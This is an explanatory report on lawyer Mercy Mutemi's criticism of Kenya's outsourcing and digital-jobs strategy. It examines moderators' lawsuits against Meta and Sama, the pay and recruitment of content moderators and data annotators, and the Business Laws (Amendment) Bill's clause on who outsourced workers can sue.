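# Mercy Mutemi's critique of Kenya's push for outsourcing and digital jobs

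## Kenya's plan for outsourcing jobs and Mutemi's place in the debate

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another company to do routine work, such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts or sorting data. President William Ruto, who took office in September 2022, promotes Kenya to foreign companies as a place to send this work and presents the jobs as an answer to youth unemployment. Some of this work is now done for social media platforms and artificial intelligence developers. Mercy Mutemi, a Nairobi lawyer who represents former Facebook content moderators in lawsuits against Meta and its contractors, argues that the government courts foreign investors at the expense of workers' protections.

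### From client to worker

Facebook's moderation for Africa shows how the arrangement works. Meta chose not to employ the people who reviewed posts from the continent. It bought the service from Sama (formerly Samasource), a San Francisco outsourcing company with large operations in Nairobi. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes Sama as the middleman that provided the bulk of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Sama hired the moderators, but they worked in Facebook's own software, which later counted against Meta in court, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

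Content moderation means reviewing posts, images and videos and removing those that break a platform's rules. Data annotation means labelling text, images or video so that AI systems can learn from them. Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, moderated Facebook content from 2019 to 2023, according to AFP's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* (2024). It then took up labelling for Microsoft, Google and Walmart, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. Cloudfactory, another outsourcing company in the city, trains an American robotics firm's AI to spot whales so that the firm's unmanned vessels do not hit them. It has 130 staff and 3,000 freelancers, AFP's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) reports, so most of its workers are not employees. Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 does not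 protect independent contractors, as the government concedes in the *National Policy on Business Process Outsourcing* (2025) of Kenya's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection.

Clients hold most of the bargaining power. Vellum's *Redefining labour in the age of AI* explains that American and European companies put moderation and data work out to tender, making outsourcing companies in different countries bid against one another. Many of the contracts last only a few months. An outsourcing company that cannot count on further work can hardly offer its staff permanent jobs, and a government that wants the contracts has a reason to keep their cost down.

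### The government's case

About a million Kenyans turn 18 each year, and AFP reports that 80 per cent end up in informal, poorly paid work. Measures of youth unemployment vary. Kenya's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection gives a rate of 15.6 per cent for people aged 20 to 24 at the end of 2022, counting only those who were available for work and had looked for it in the previous four weeks. Adding the "potential labour force", roughly those who want a job but don't meet that test, raises the figure to 30.4 per cent, or about a million people in that age group. Semafor's *Kenyan president’s problematic promise of Big Tech jobs* (2023) cites census data that put unemployment among young Kenyans at 38.9 per cent. On any of these measures, an industry that needs many workers and will take them straight from school or college has an obvious appeal.

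India and the Philippines are the models for Kenya's plan. Both built large export industries on this kind of work and then moved into better-paid services. India went from back-office processing into software and IT, and the Philippines went from telephone support into finance, accounting and healthcare. Invest Kenya's *Business Process Outsourcing (BPO) investment opportunity in Kenya* (2026), a prospectus from the state investment agency, values India's industry at $254 billion, the Philippines' at $37.9 billion and Kenya's at about $700 million. These totals cover "global business services", which include BPO, IT consulting and cloud services. Rising wages in both Asian countries give clients a reason to look elsewhere.

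Kenya promotes itself to those clients on English, a convenient time zone, six undersea internet cables and price. Invest Kenya estimates that running one contact-centre seat costs about 83 per cent less in Kenya than in the United States. Kenya also offers tax breaks. In a special economic zone, an area with its own tax and customs rules, a company pays 10 per cent corporate tax for its first ten years and 15 per cent for the next ten, before the rate rises to 30 per cent. In an export processing zone, it pays no corporate tax for ten years. The government can designate a single building as an export processing zone, so an outsourcing company need not move to an industrial park. Invest Kenya gives Sama's premises in Nairobi as one example.

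For workers, the main investment is in training and internet access. The government has announced 1,450 digital hubs, one for every ward in the country, where young people can get online and learn skills for remote work. An earlier government scheme, Ajira Digital, was launched in 2016 to teach digital skills to more than a million young people every year, but it has trained about 336,000 in total and connected some 109,000 to digital work.

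The best evidence for the plan is probably Tatu City, a special economic zone outside Nairobi, where the contact-centre company CCI Global has built a $50 million facility. The company employs about 5,500 people in Kenya. Its Kenyan chief executive, Rishi Jatania, started as a call-centre agent and told AFP that the work is entry-level but can lead to a real career. The comparison with India and the Philippines is weak, though, because those countries moved into higher-skilled work while entry-level jobs remained available, and Invest Kenya itself estimates that AI could replace about 40 per cent of jobs in global business services.

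### One million jobs, by several dates

The government's main jobs target varies between sources and even within them. In October 2023, Semafor reported it as one million BPO jobs, with no deadline. President Ruto gave two versions in his speech at the opening of CCI's centre on 10 May 2024, *Remarks During the Launch of CCI Global (Kenya)* (Ruto, 2024). He first promised to enable at least one million digital workers over the next five years, that is, by 2029, and two paragraphs later promised over one million digital jobs by 2026. In a March 2026 prospectus, Invest Kenya describes a 2024 commitment to 500,000 BPO jobs "in the near term" and one million digital jobs by 2026. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it gives the goal as at least 500,000 jobs in the digital and BPO sectors together within five years.

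Ruto had made his largest jobs claim earlier, after a September 2023 tour of Silicon Valley, where he met Apple's Tim Cook and senior executives of Intel, Alphabet and Microsoft. At a church service in Nairobi on 1 October, he said that Google, Intel and Apple were all looking for online workers and wanted "100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 workers" from among Kenya's youth. Google told Semafor that it shared the president's vision but described much more limited hiring, of engineers, designers and researchers for its Nairobi development centre. It then had just under 180,000 employees worldwide. Edwin Sifuna, an opposition senator, dismissed the promises as lies. Ben Roberts of Liquid Intelligent Technologies, a digital services company, interpreted them more generously, suggesting that the technology companies would not hire on that scale themselves but might reach larger numbers through local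 partners. This would again be outsourcing, so even if the jobs arrived, most of the workers would not be working for Google.

Official counts of the current workforce are far lower. Invest Kenya estimates that the wider category of global business services employed about 36,000 people in 2025, which its *BPO Sector Pack* (2025) puts at 3.3 per cent of Africa's BPO workforce. John Tanui, the principal secretary for ICT, said in January 2025 that the sector had created over 40,000 jobs, according to Xinhua's *40,000 jobs created in Kenya's business process outsourcing sector* (2025). Genesis, a consultancy, told AFP that the workforce could grow from about 35,000 to 100,000 within three or four years if the government helped.

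So in the year by which Ruto had promised a million jobs, the sector employs about 4 per cent of that number. In the agency's own accelerated scenario, Kenyan BPO revenue grows from $270 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2030. If employment rose in step with revenue, the number of jobs would rise from 36,000 to roughly 134,000, still only about a quarter of the 500,000 target.

A broader definition gives the opposite result. *Trade and Labour* (2025), from the World Economic Forum and Geneva Graduate Institute, puts 1.9 million Kenyans in "digital jobs", of whom 1.2 million are gig workers. By that count Kenya passed its million early, but largely with people who pick up tasks and have no employer, unlike workers in the contact-centre posts that Ruto was celebrating at Tatu City. His speech did not define a digital job. Kenya's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection also admits that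 the national statistics do not adequately cover BPO, so outsiders have little means of checking progress. The industry is real and growing, but the figure of a million is better read as promotional.

### Mutemi and the moderators' cases

Mutemi founded the Nairobi law firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates and is executive director of The Oversight Lab, an organisation that brings and supports legal challenges over technology and labour in Africa. Senior lawyers warned her against starting her own practice at 25, she told Business Daily in October 2026; they expected it to fail and thought that a young woman should wait. Her best-known opponent is Meta. Besides the moderators, she has represented two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, who with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, accuse the company's algorithms of spreading hateful content during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. They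 want a fund of $1.6 billion for victims. (AP attaches the same sum to the moderators' claim, probably by confusion.)

That Ethiopian case is separate from the labour disputes but bears on the government's plan. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Having the work done in Nairobi therefore exposed the company to Kenyan law. Gathimba argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

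Moderators have brought two lawsuits in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated for Sama in Nairobi, filed the first in May 2022 against Meta and Sama, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. The second arose from the closure of the Nairobi moderation hub in early 2023, which eliminated over 200 jobs by Nothias's count. That March, 183 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the outsourcing company that took over the work. They allege that they lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel then blocked them from the same roles, according to Reuters' *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024). AP reports about 185 plaintiffs. DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) gives 185 as the number dismissed, which seems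 to conflate the moderators who sued with all those who lost their jobs. Meta says that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts have no authority over a company registered elsewhere. Sama has said that it followed Kenyan law.

Most of the litigation so far has concerned whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. The labour court ruled that it can, in February 2023 for Motaung's case and in April for the case over the dismissals. In June a judge issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, failed later that year, and Mutemi accused the companies of buying time. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed both of Meta's appeals as "devoid of merit" (quoted in Reuters' *Kenya court finds Meta can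 be sued over moderator layoffs*). The moderators can therefore take Meta to trial in Kenya, but the ruling did not decide whether Meta or Sama had wronged them. Neither case appears to have reached a judgment by November 2026, four and a half years after Motaung filed. A separate group of 30 former moderators is suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

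Mutemi objects to the terms on which outsourced work comes to Kenya, not to the work itself. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 her organisation, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation for affected data workers, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of BPO. The call for regulation implies that she expects the industry to stay. Her organisation's central complaint is that workers are left to pursue the outsourcing company while the client that benefits from their labour avoids liability. The government concedes much of the criticism of working conditions. The labour ministry's policy lists low pay and high stress among the sector's failings, and treats the 2024 appeal ruling as a reason to write new protections. The two sides are much further apart on liability, since the Business Laws Bill, now in dispute,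 would direct workers' claims at the outsourcing company. AFP found that many in the industry fear the litigation over Sama will scare clients away. Clients who buy moderation a few months at a time can leave quickly.

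## Are these good jobs? Content moderation and data annotation in Nairobi

Mutemi's case against the government's plan is more about the quality of the jobs than their number. She made it most fully in an interview with Isobel Cockerell of the news site Coda Story, after the Court of Appeal's September 2024 ruling. She repeated much of it on Radio Generation, a Kenyan station, in April 2026.

### Mutemi's argument

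Mutemi says the Kenyan government describes its relationship with big technology companies as a "partnership". She calls it exploitation, because Kenya does not negotiate as an equal and the companies can tell it to take the work as it is or lose it. She also argues that the work does not teach Kenyans to build AI systems of their own. They label data for companies such as Tesla and Walmart, but they receive the work in small pieces and are not trained in how AI works.

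She also argues that many recruits do not know what they are agreeing to, because the outsourcing company places the advertisement, hides the client's name and does not mention content moderation. She told Radio Generation that one man took an administrative job and later found himself reviewing harmful content (Owuor, 2026, *Mutemi: Kenya's AI workforce facing exploitation despite global demand*). Some workers leave the job too unwell to work again, so their relatives lose an income and have to care for them. Mutemi concludes that the government cannot show a gain simply by announcing 10,000 more jobs.

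For similar reasons, she rejects the name "Silicon Savannah", which Kenya uses to promote itself as a technology hub. She thinks Silicon Valley is a poor model for a country's development, and that American companies have treated Kenya's digital ambitions as a chance to offload dangerous work they do not want done at home. She would accept dangerous work in Kenya if employers provided proper care and respected workers' rights.

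### Bargaining power and pay

Mutemi's point about unequal bargaining is easiest to support for the outsourcing companies, which bid against rivals in other countries. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, interviewed workers and managers at three Sama centres in Kenya and Uganda and concluded that this competition leaves little room to raise wages. The Kenyan state has a little more bargaining power. The Outsourcing Association of Kenya is pressing for tax breaks and cheaper work permits, but AFP describes the negotiations as tough because the government needs revenue. Ministers evidently resist some of investors' demands, but protecting tax revenue doesn't necessarily protect workers.

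Weak bargaining should be most visible in pay. CBS News reports that Kenyans who train AI earn $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax. Contracts point to a similar range, though researchers rarely see them. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained some through European data-protection law, which lets people request the personal data a company holds on them. Five former workers, three based in Kenya and two in Nigeria, sent requests to Teleperformance, headquartered in Paris, and Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands. Four received a contract or appointment letter.

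The two Teleperformance documents set monthly pay at 30,000 and 36,000 shillings. The two Sama moderators each earned 60,000 shillings a month, including a 20,000-shilling allowance. These amounts come to roughly $1.20 to $2.40 an hour, at 45 hours a week and about 129 shillings to the dollar.

Good figures on American moderators' pay are scarce. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) found 31 moderators in the United States advertising on the freelance site Upwork, at a median of $20 an hour. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 19 American moderators, 58 per cent of whom earned at least $90,000 a year. At their average of just under 38 hours a week, $90,000 is about $46 an hour. Both samples are tiny, and the Upwork figures are asking rates. Even $20 an hour is about eight to seventeen times the pay in the Kenyan contracts.

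That gap measures what a client can save by sending the work to Nairobi, and so how the client and the worker divide the benefit. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, according to documents that CBS News reviewed. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that the workers received less than $2, so at most 16 per cent of the price reached them as wages. Sama had to pay for offices, managers and software out of the rest, so it was not all profit. But if Sama had doubled a $2 wage and passed on the full cost, OpenAI's price would have risen to $14.50, still well below the American freelance rate, so a client could probably afford better pay.

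Rent and food cost far less in Nairobi than in California, so the minimum wage and the living wage are better tests of whether a Kenyan worker can live on the pay. The minimum wage is the legal floor, while a living wage is an estimate of what a worker and their dependants need for a basic but decent life. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions, applied both tests to Sama in its *AI Supply Chain Assessment*. It confirmed that Sama pays above the statutory minimum, reliably and on time. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 685 shillings, to 30,805 (about $238).

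Sama says it sets pay using the Anker methodology, a widely used way to estimate living wages. Fairwork found that Sama's version leaves out the cost of feeding dependants, although food is usually the largest expense in a poor household. It also found that the new salary is below independent estimates that include dependants. Some of the workers it interviewed described living "hand to mouth" or borrowing to get by. The salary is legal, but a worker with children would probably struggle on it.

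Sama's benefits are better than its pay. Workers on fixed-term contracts get private health insurance and annual, sick, maternity and paternity leave, but casual workers do not. Sama also changed its policies when Fairwork raised problems. Workers had reported that meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours, and the company now counts all of these as working time. Fairwork still gave Sama three out of ten, down from five in 2023, partly because it could not confirm that the company had kept seven of its earlier commitments.

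Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence, so a missing point in Sama's score does not prove a violation. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent workers in Kenya and Uganda, found through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and a public call. People with grievances may have been more likely to come forward. Sama could have helped correct for this, but it refused Fairwork access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey.

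Workers outside the large centres seem to do worse. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveys 57 Kenyan data workers, some employed by outsourcing companies and others taking tasks on online platforms. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main source of work, and men about 26,100. After adjusting for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, reached WageIndicator's "living tariff", which adds the costs that self-employed people bear themselves, such as internet access, electricity and insurance. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work in the month. WageIndicator ran the survey with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group, during a wave of layoffs, and the percentages are rough because so few workers volunteered.

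### What recruits are told

The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered support much of what Mutemi says about recruitment. Teleperformance hired one worker as a "Swahili customer service representative" and said orally that the job would only involve translation, but the work turned out to be content moderation. Another worker, also hired for customer service, both took calls for companies such as the fashion retailer Zalando and moderated content.

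Sama was slightly more open. It used the title "Content Moderator" in its offer letters and contract extensions but left it out of the main employment contracts. Only one of the two Sama workers received a description of the work. It listed a duty to "resolve inquiries empathetically" and referred to reports of abuse on the site, but did not mention content moderation, traumatic material or psychological risk.

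Sama's confidentiality agreements made it harder for later recruits to find out. They covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted five years after a worker left, and allowed Sama to seek court orders against anyone who broke them. Sama did not give the two workers copies when it hired them. This fits Mutemi's account of moderators who know they are being harmed but are too afraid of the agreement to speak.

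Five people are too few to show how common any of this is. All five had already spoken publicly about their working conditions, and members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote the study. But its main evidence is the companies' own paperwork, which the workers' opinions could not have changed. Other Teleperformance workers have given similar accounts. According to ZAM, foreign employees told openDemocracy that the company had brought them to Kenya on tourist visas for jobs with attractive titles, and that they had ended up moderating TikTok videos of murder, rape and child abuse.

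### Harm, counselling and the premium

Moderation and annotation carry different risks, although the two jobs overlap. Annotators who label photographs for a retailer may be bored and underpaid. Others label text describing sexual violence to train a chatbot to avoid it, as Mutemi says Kenyans did for ChatGPT, and their exposure to disturbing material is much closer to a moderator's.

The American moderators in *I've Seen Enough* averaged 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of the 19 had handled material showing child abuse. High pay does not prevent that exposure. Moderators in Kenya face it under tight time limits. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), one moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region said he had to review footage of the war there. The automated system flagged many ambiguous posts, which he said lowered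 reviewers' scores and bonuses.

Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents called their work mentally exhausting, but exhaustion is not lasting illness, and neither this survey nor Fairwork's interviews included clinical assessments. Fairwork's findings also mostly describe annotation, because they date from after Sama gave up content moderation in March 2023. Neither source can establish how many former moderators are unable to work, which is the most serious part of Mutemi's argument.

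According to Outsource Accelerator, Meta and OpenAI told CBS's *60 Minutes* that they were committed to safe conditions, including fair wages and access to counselling. Sama has expanded its wellness support, and its policy on workplace illness now covers mental health conditions caused by the job. These are improvements on paper, but the policy change came after Sama had left content moderation.

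Festus Kiragu, who runs Cloudfactory in Kenya, makes a better argument for the industry. He told AFP that workers want moderation jobs because the work pays a premium. Adults in many industries take dangerous work for higher pay, and stopping them could leave them poorer. Kiragu also accepts that moderation is harmful enough to need limits, and he would have people do it for two months and then do something else.

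The evidence for a premium is mixed. The 60,000 shillings in the Sama moderators' contracts is almost twice the company's lowest salary in 2025. Vota (2026) reports in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that when Sama dropped its OpenAI work in early 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid tasks. At Teleperformance, however, the worker who mainly moderated earned 6,000 shillings a month less than the one who mainly answered calls. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* and reported that the workers lacked compensation for exposure to graphic content.

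Even where moderation does pay more, Kiragu's argument holds only if people know the risk before they accept the job, so recruitment is the most important point in the dispute. Someone who signs up for translation has not chosen to risk their health for higher pay, and may find it hard to leave after giving up other work or moving to Nairobi.

### Incomes, skills and the value of a job

According to Vota, Sama told a meeting in New York in March 2017 that its workers' earnings rose fourfold after four years. But its data on former workers were thin. A 2016 audit found that only 32 per cent of those sampled had completed the company's follow-up survey.

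A randomised trial by economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a much better test. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills and were randomly assigned to three groups. One group of 286 took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama. Another group of 548 took the course and received a referral for a job there. The remaining 281 were a control group and got neither. About half of the referral group eventually worked at Sama.

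After two and a half years, the referral group earned on average 37 per cent more than the control group's 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower than the control group's 30 per cent. Women gained most, earning 60 per cent more than women in the control group. The referral group also rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale and received about 1,000 shillings a month less from relatives and the government. The jobs seem to have reduced the burden on these families, whereas Mutemi fears that such jobs increase it.

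The evidence for the fourfold claim is weaker. Average earnings in the control group more than tripled over the same period, from about 3,700 shillings to 13,440, without help from Sama. Most applicants were in their twenties and out of work when they applied, so their incomes were likely to rise anyway. The referral group worked 22 per cent more hours than the control group but, on these averages, earned only about 12 per cent more per hour, so most of the difference in earnings came from having more work.

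The trial's main limitation is the kind of work it covered. Atkin and colleagues describe the jobs as image tagging, data classification and similar tasks, and they did not measure trauma. They partnered with Sama and finished their surveys around the start of the pandemic in 2020, when pay and benefits at Sama averaged $301 a month, about two and a half times the minimum wage. The results are good evidence that annotation jobs helped poor young people in Nairobi, but they cannot be used to defend content moderation.

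The trial partly supports Mutemi on skills. The course alone did not clearly raise earnings or employment, although experience on the job may have helped more. Former Sama workers earned about 8,200 shillings a month more than the control group, though they were about as likely to be unemployed. Sama had chosen whom to hire, so ability may explain some of the difference.

Workers who stay in the industry are less positive. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers elsewhere do not value his experience. An accounting graduate interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's article had also spent eight years in data work. Annotation experience probably helps some people find another job, but Mutemi has a larger benefit in mind, the ability to build AI in Kenya, and the trial did not test for that.

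Mutemi told Radio Generation that when companies say they recruit from poor backgrounds, they mean people desperate enough to accept any conditions. Sama's course did recruit in low-income settlements. A formal job can make a large difference to people with few alternatives, but having few alternatives also makes it hard for them to refuse unpaid overtime or disturbing work.

Her objection to counting jobs is also largely right, even for annotation. At the end of the trial, 37 in every 100 people in the referral group were working at Sama. Ruto's way of counting would add all 37 to the million, but only about 10 fewer people in every 100 were unemployed than in the control group. Most of the other Sama workers would probably have found some work without Sama, though often for fewer hours and less money.

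## The bill on who can be sued by outsourced workers

A moderator who becomes ill from the work can currently try to sue both the outsourcing company and the client in Kenya. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, or Senate Bill No. 51, would make the outsourcing company responsible for such claims. Mutemi says this would give technology companies immunity. The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot, says it would bring jobs to Kenya without weakening workers' rights. Only the Senate had passed the bill by August 2025, although some reports say it became law that month. It was apparently still before the National Assembly in early December 2026.

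### Two years in Parliament

Sama complained in 2023 that the lawsuits were chilling the outsourcing sector, and the government promised to clear barriers to it. Ruto later made a similar promise at an independence celebration attended by Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive. He thanked Meta for considering Kenya and said his government was reworking the law to make outsourcing easier. SOMO's *Kenya*, from a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, dates the speech to March 2024, six months before the Court of Appeal ruled against Meta. (Kenya celebrates independence in December, so either the month or the occasion is probably wrong.)

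Cheruiyot's bill is dated 11 November 2024, less than two months after the appeal ruling. It would amend six Acts, and most of its 24 clauses concern foreign investors, affordable housing and counterfeit goods. Only clauses 10 to 12 deal with employment.

At a town hall meeting in Nairobi on 9 December 2024, Ruto said that Sama had faced "real trouble" in court and had nearly moved most of its operations to Uganda. He told the company's representative that the law had changed, so "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". But the Senate had not yet begun to consider the bill. It held the first reading on 18 March 2025, the second on 29 May and the third on 7 August, according to *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a page on Mzalendo, a Kenyan site that tracks Parliament.

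Another bill with the same name may explain some of the confusion. Mzalendo lists the National Assembly's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, No. 49 of 2024, under the name of Kimani Ichung'wah, its majority leader. Kenya Law's *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) records that Ruto signed that bill on 11 December, two days after the town hall. Even MPs seem to have mixed up the two. When the Senate's bill reached the National Assembly, Zamzam Mohamed and Parashina Sakimba both praised the powers they said it would give the Central Bank, but the bill as introduced contains nothing about the Central Bank.

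The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners, including digital workers and labour rights advocates, asked the High Court to stop the bill before the National Assembly could consider it. They said senators had never seriously considered their written comments. They also alleged that the Senate's trade committee had not consulted adequately or tabled a report on public participation before the vote. Lawi (2026), in *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*, reported on 10 June that Justice Bahati Mwamuye had dismissed the petition as premature. The judge reasoned that a bill is not yet law, that the National Assembly could still change or reject it, and that the petitioners could make their case there.

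Mwamuye did not find that the Senate had consulted properly. If the bill passes, the petitioners can return to court with the same complaint. Until then, much depends on how seriously the National Assembly listens to them. The signs so far are mixed. Ojiambo Oundo, an MP, credited Ichung'wah with raising the issue of what it costs for both Houses to consult the public on the same bill. But Ichung'wah also asked for the debate to stop so that the trade committee could finish its consultations.

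The House opened that debate on 30 June 2026 and adjourned it the same day, according to the official record in Mzalendo's *Hansard Summary* (2026). *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that leaders of gig workers' groups called for changes to clauses 10, 11 and 12 on 8 July. The Senate's bill was not among the six that Ruto signed on 26 November, since allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes all six as National Assembly bills. It may not become law soon, because Kuria Kimani, who chairs the National Assembly's finance committee, has said that the committee will recommend an amendment, and any change would send the bill back to the Senate.

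### The liability clause

Suppose an outsourcing company in Nairobi hires a woman to review posts for a social media platform, and she develops post-traumatic stress. Under current law, she can sue the outsourcing company as her employer. She can also try to sue the platform, arguing that it controlled her work closely enough to share responsibility. The Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who has entered into a "contract of service" to employ someone. Such a contract can be oral or implied, so the platform can't rebut her argument just by showing that she never signed one.

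The former Facebook moderators are making this kind of argument. They say Meta supervised the work, set its terms, and designed and managed the software. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

Clause 11 of the bill would add a section to the Employment Act. Under the version in the Parliament of Kenya's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), an outsourcing company would have to answer for any claim connected with an employee's contract of service. It could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from the employee's work. The woman in the example could therefore still sue the outsourcing company, even though the platform benefited from her work.

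Ruto's description was therefore almost the opposite of what is in the bill. He told Sama that it would be safe from lawsuits, but clause 11 makes companies like Sama the ones that must answer for claims. Perrigo (2024) pointed out the error within two days in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*. The clause is also about employment contracts, so the bill would not protect anyone "on any matter". For example, it would not affect the case of the Ethiopians suing Meta over hateful posts, who were never employees of Meta or Sama.

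The bill's effect on the platform is less certain. Perrigo wrote that the bill "explicitly prevents" workers from drawing clients into lawsuits against their contractors, and SOMO concludes that workers could sue Sama but not Meta. The bill as introduced contains no such prohibition. It makes the outsourcing company responsible, but not solely responsible, and does not change the rule on implied contracts. Its definition of an employer is nearly the same as the current one.

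The platform's lawyers would have to argue that Parliament, by assigning responsibility to the outsourcing company, meant to relieve the client of it. A court might well agree, especially since the bill's supporters have said they want to reassure investors. Clause 11 would also help the platform, because it requires the outsourcing company to provide workers with the tools they need, even if those tools belong to the client. Meta could use this to argue that owning the software did not make it an employer.

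The bill defines business process outsourcing as transferring an organisation's activities and "decision rights" to another company. If the platform kept control over how the woman did her job, her lawyers could reply that it had never transferred those rights and that the arrangement fell outside the new rules.

Mutemi's claim of immunity thus goes further than the text, although the danger she identifies is real. Workers have most to lose when the outsourcing company cannot pay. Removing clients from these cases would also give them less reason to pay for counselling or check how contractors treat people. Parliament could settle most of the doubt by adding a sentence saying that the clause does not affect claims against clients. Workers would then keep the one clear advantage of clause 11, that the outsourcing company could no longer shift the blame to someone else.

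### Claims based on constitutional rights

Mutemi does not expect the bill to stop the existing cases against Meta. She told Perrigo that they allege human rights violations as well as breaches of employment law, so the constitution protects them whatever Parliament does to the Employment Act. She is right that an ordinary Act cannot remove a constitutional right. Clause 11 covers only claims relating to the contract of service, and the bill has no provision applying it to lawsuits already filed.

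This argument weakens the claim that the bill grants immunity, since workers could still sue a technology company for violating their constitutional rights. But a worker who wants unpaid overtime or compensation for unfair dismissal would probably find it harder to hold the client liable under the bill, and would have to prove something more serious to bring a constitutional claim. Daniel Motaung's allegations of human trafficking and union-busting are much better suited to such a claim than a dispute over a few hours' pay.

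Cheruiyot responds that workers would lose nothing because Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. The bill does not repeal the rules on leave, pay or dismissal, but those rules bind employers, and the moderators are arguing that Meta should count as one. If the bill makes that argument harder to win, keeping the rules in force would do little to help them against Meta.

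### What workers would gain

Mutemi agrees that the law needs updating for gig and platform work, but says this bill offers workers no protection. Ichung'wah presents the bill as an overdue reform for people who work remotely. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he told MPs that the Employment Act was written for employees with an appointment letter and a physical place of work, and that clause 10 would fully recognise remote workers in outsourcing and IT services.

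The current Act is broader than he suggested. It defines an employee as someone employed for wages or a salary, whether or not they work in an office, and an oral agreement is enough to create the contract. Someone who labels images at home for a monthly salary is therefore already an employee. Clause 10 would make this explicit, which could help some workers avoid a dispute with their employer, but it would not give them a new right.

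Freelancers have the most to gain from the bill. Clause 10 extends the definition of an employee to include "a person who performs his duties remotely or on-site" within an outsourcing arrangement. On a broad reading, this might cover freelancers like Cloudfactory's, whom the Act now leaves out. Irene Mayaka, an MP who supports the bill, linked the new definitions to Parliament's discussions about helping gig workers. But the definition still begins with people employed for wages or a salary, and an employer must still have a contract of service with the worker. A company could argue that its freelancers meet neither condition. If Parliament wants to protect freelancers, it should state more clearly that the definition covers them.

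Oundo raised the opposite concern, telling the House that the bill would turn agents into employees and make businesses liable for everything their agents did. He seems to have misread the bill, because it includes agents in its definition of an employer, as the current Act does.

Supporters also point to the duties the bill would place on outsourcing companies. One supporter said in a parliamentary speech recorded by Mzalendo that outsourcing is a huge business that Kenya has never regulated, and that the bill would bring it under proper rules. Besides answering for workers' claims, the companies would have to give employees the tools and resources to do their jobs effectively. Clause 12 would add remote locations to the health and safety law's definition of a workplace. That definition already covers any "location" where someone is working, so the change is again mostly a clarification.

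None of these duties addresses the worst problems in moderation. The bill does not require a company to tell recruits that they will see violent material, to limit the time they spend on it or to provide counselling. A broad reading of "resources" might include psychological support, but workers would have to persuade a court of that. Kimani told the House that remote workers need safeguards against abuse and should have the same rights as everyone else, though he considered the existing rules on leave, holidays and working hours sufficient.

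Mutemi's objection about counting jobs could also be made against the bill's clauses on investment. To decide whether a foreign investment benefits Kenya, officials would look at whether it creates jobs, brings skills or technology and adds to government revenue. Most of this test comes from existing law, and the bill adds nothing on pay or safety, although officials could consider "other factors". Kimani's proposed amendment would make investors report how many people they had hired and what technology they had passed on to Kenyans. He said some companies claim large tax breaks for special economic zones that turn out to be empty land. The reports would help expose such abuse, but a moderation centre could meet the requirement and still treat its workers badly.

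### Who asked for the change

Mutemi calls the bill "legislative capture", meaning that private interests have taken control of lawmaking. She told SOMO that the bill began with a court case rather than with members of Parliament. The dispute reached the president, who announced that something would happen, and Parliament then began enacting it.

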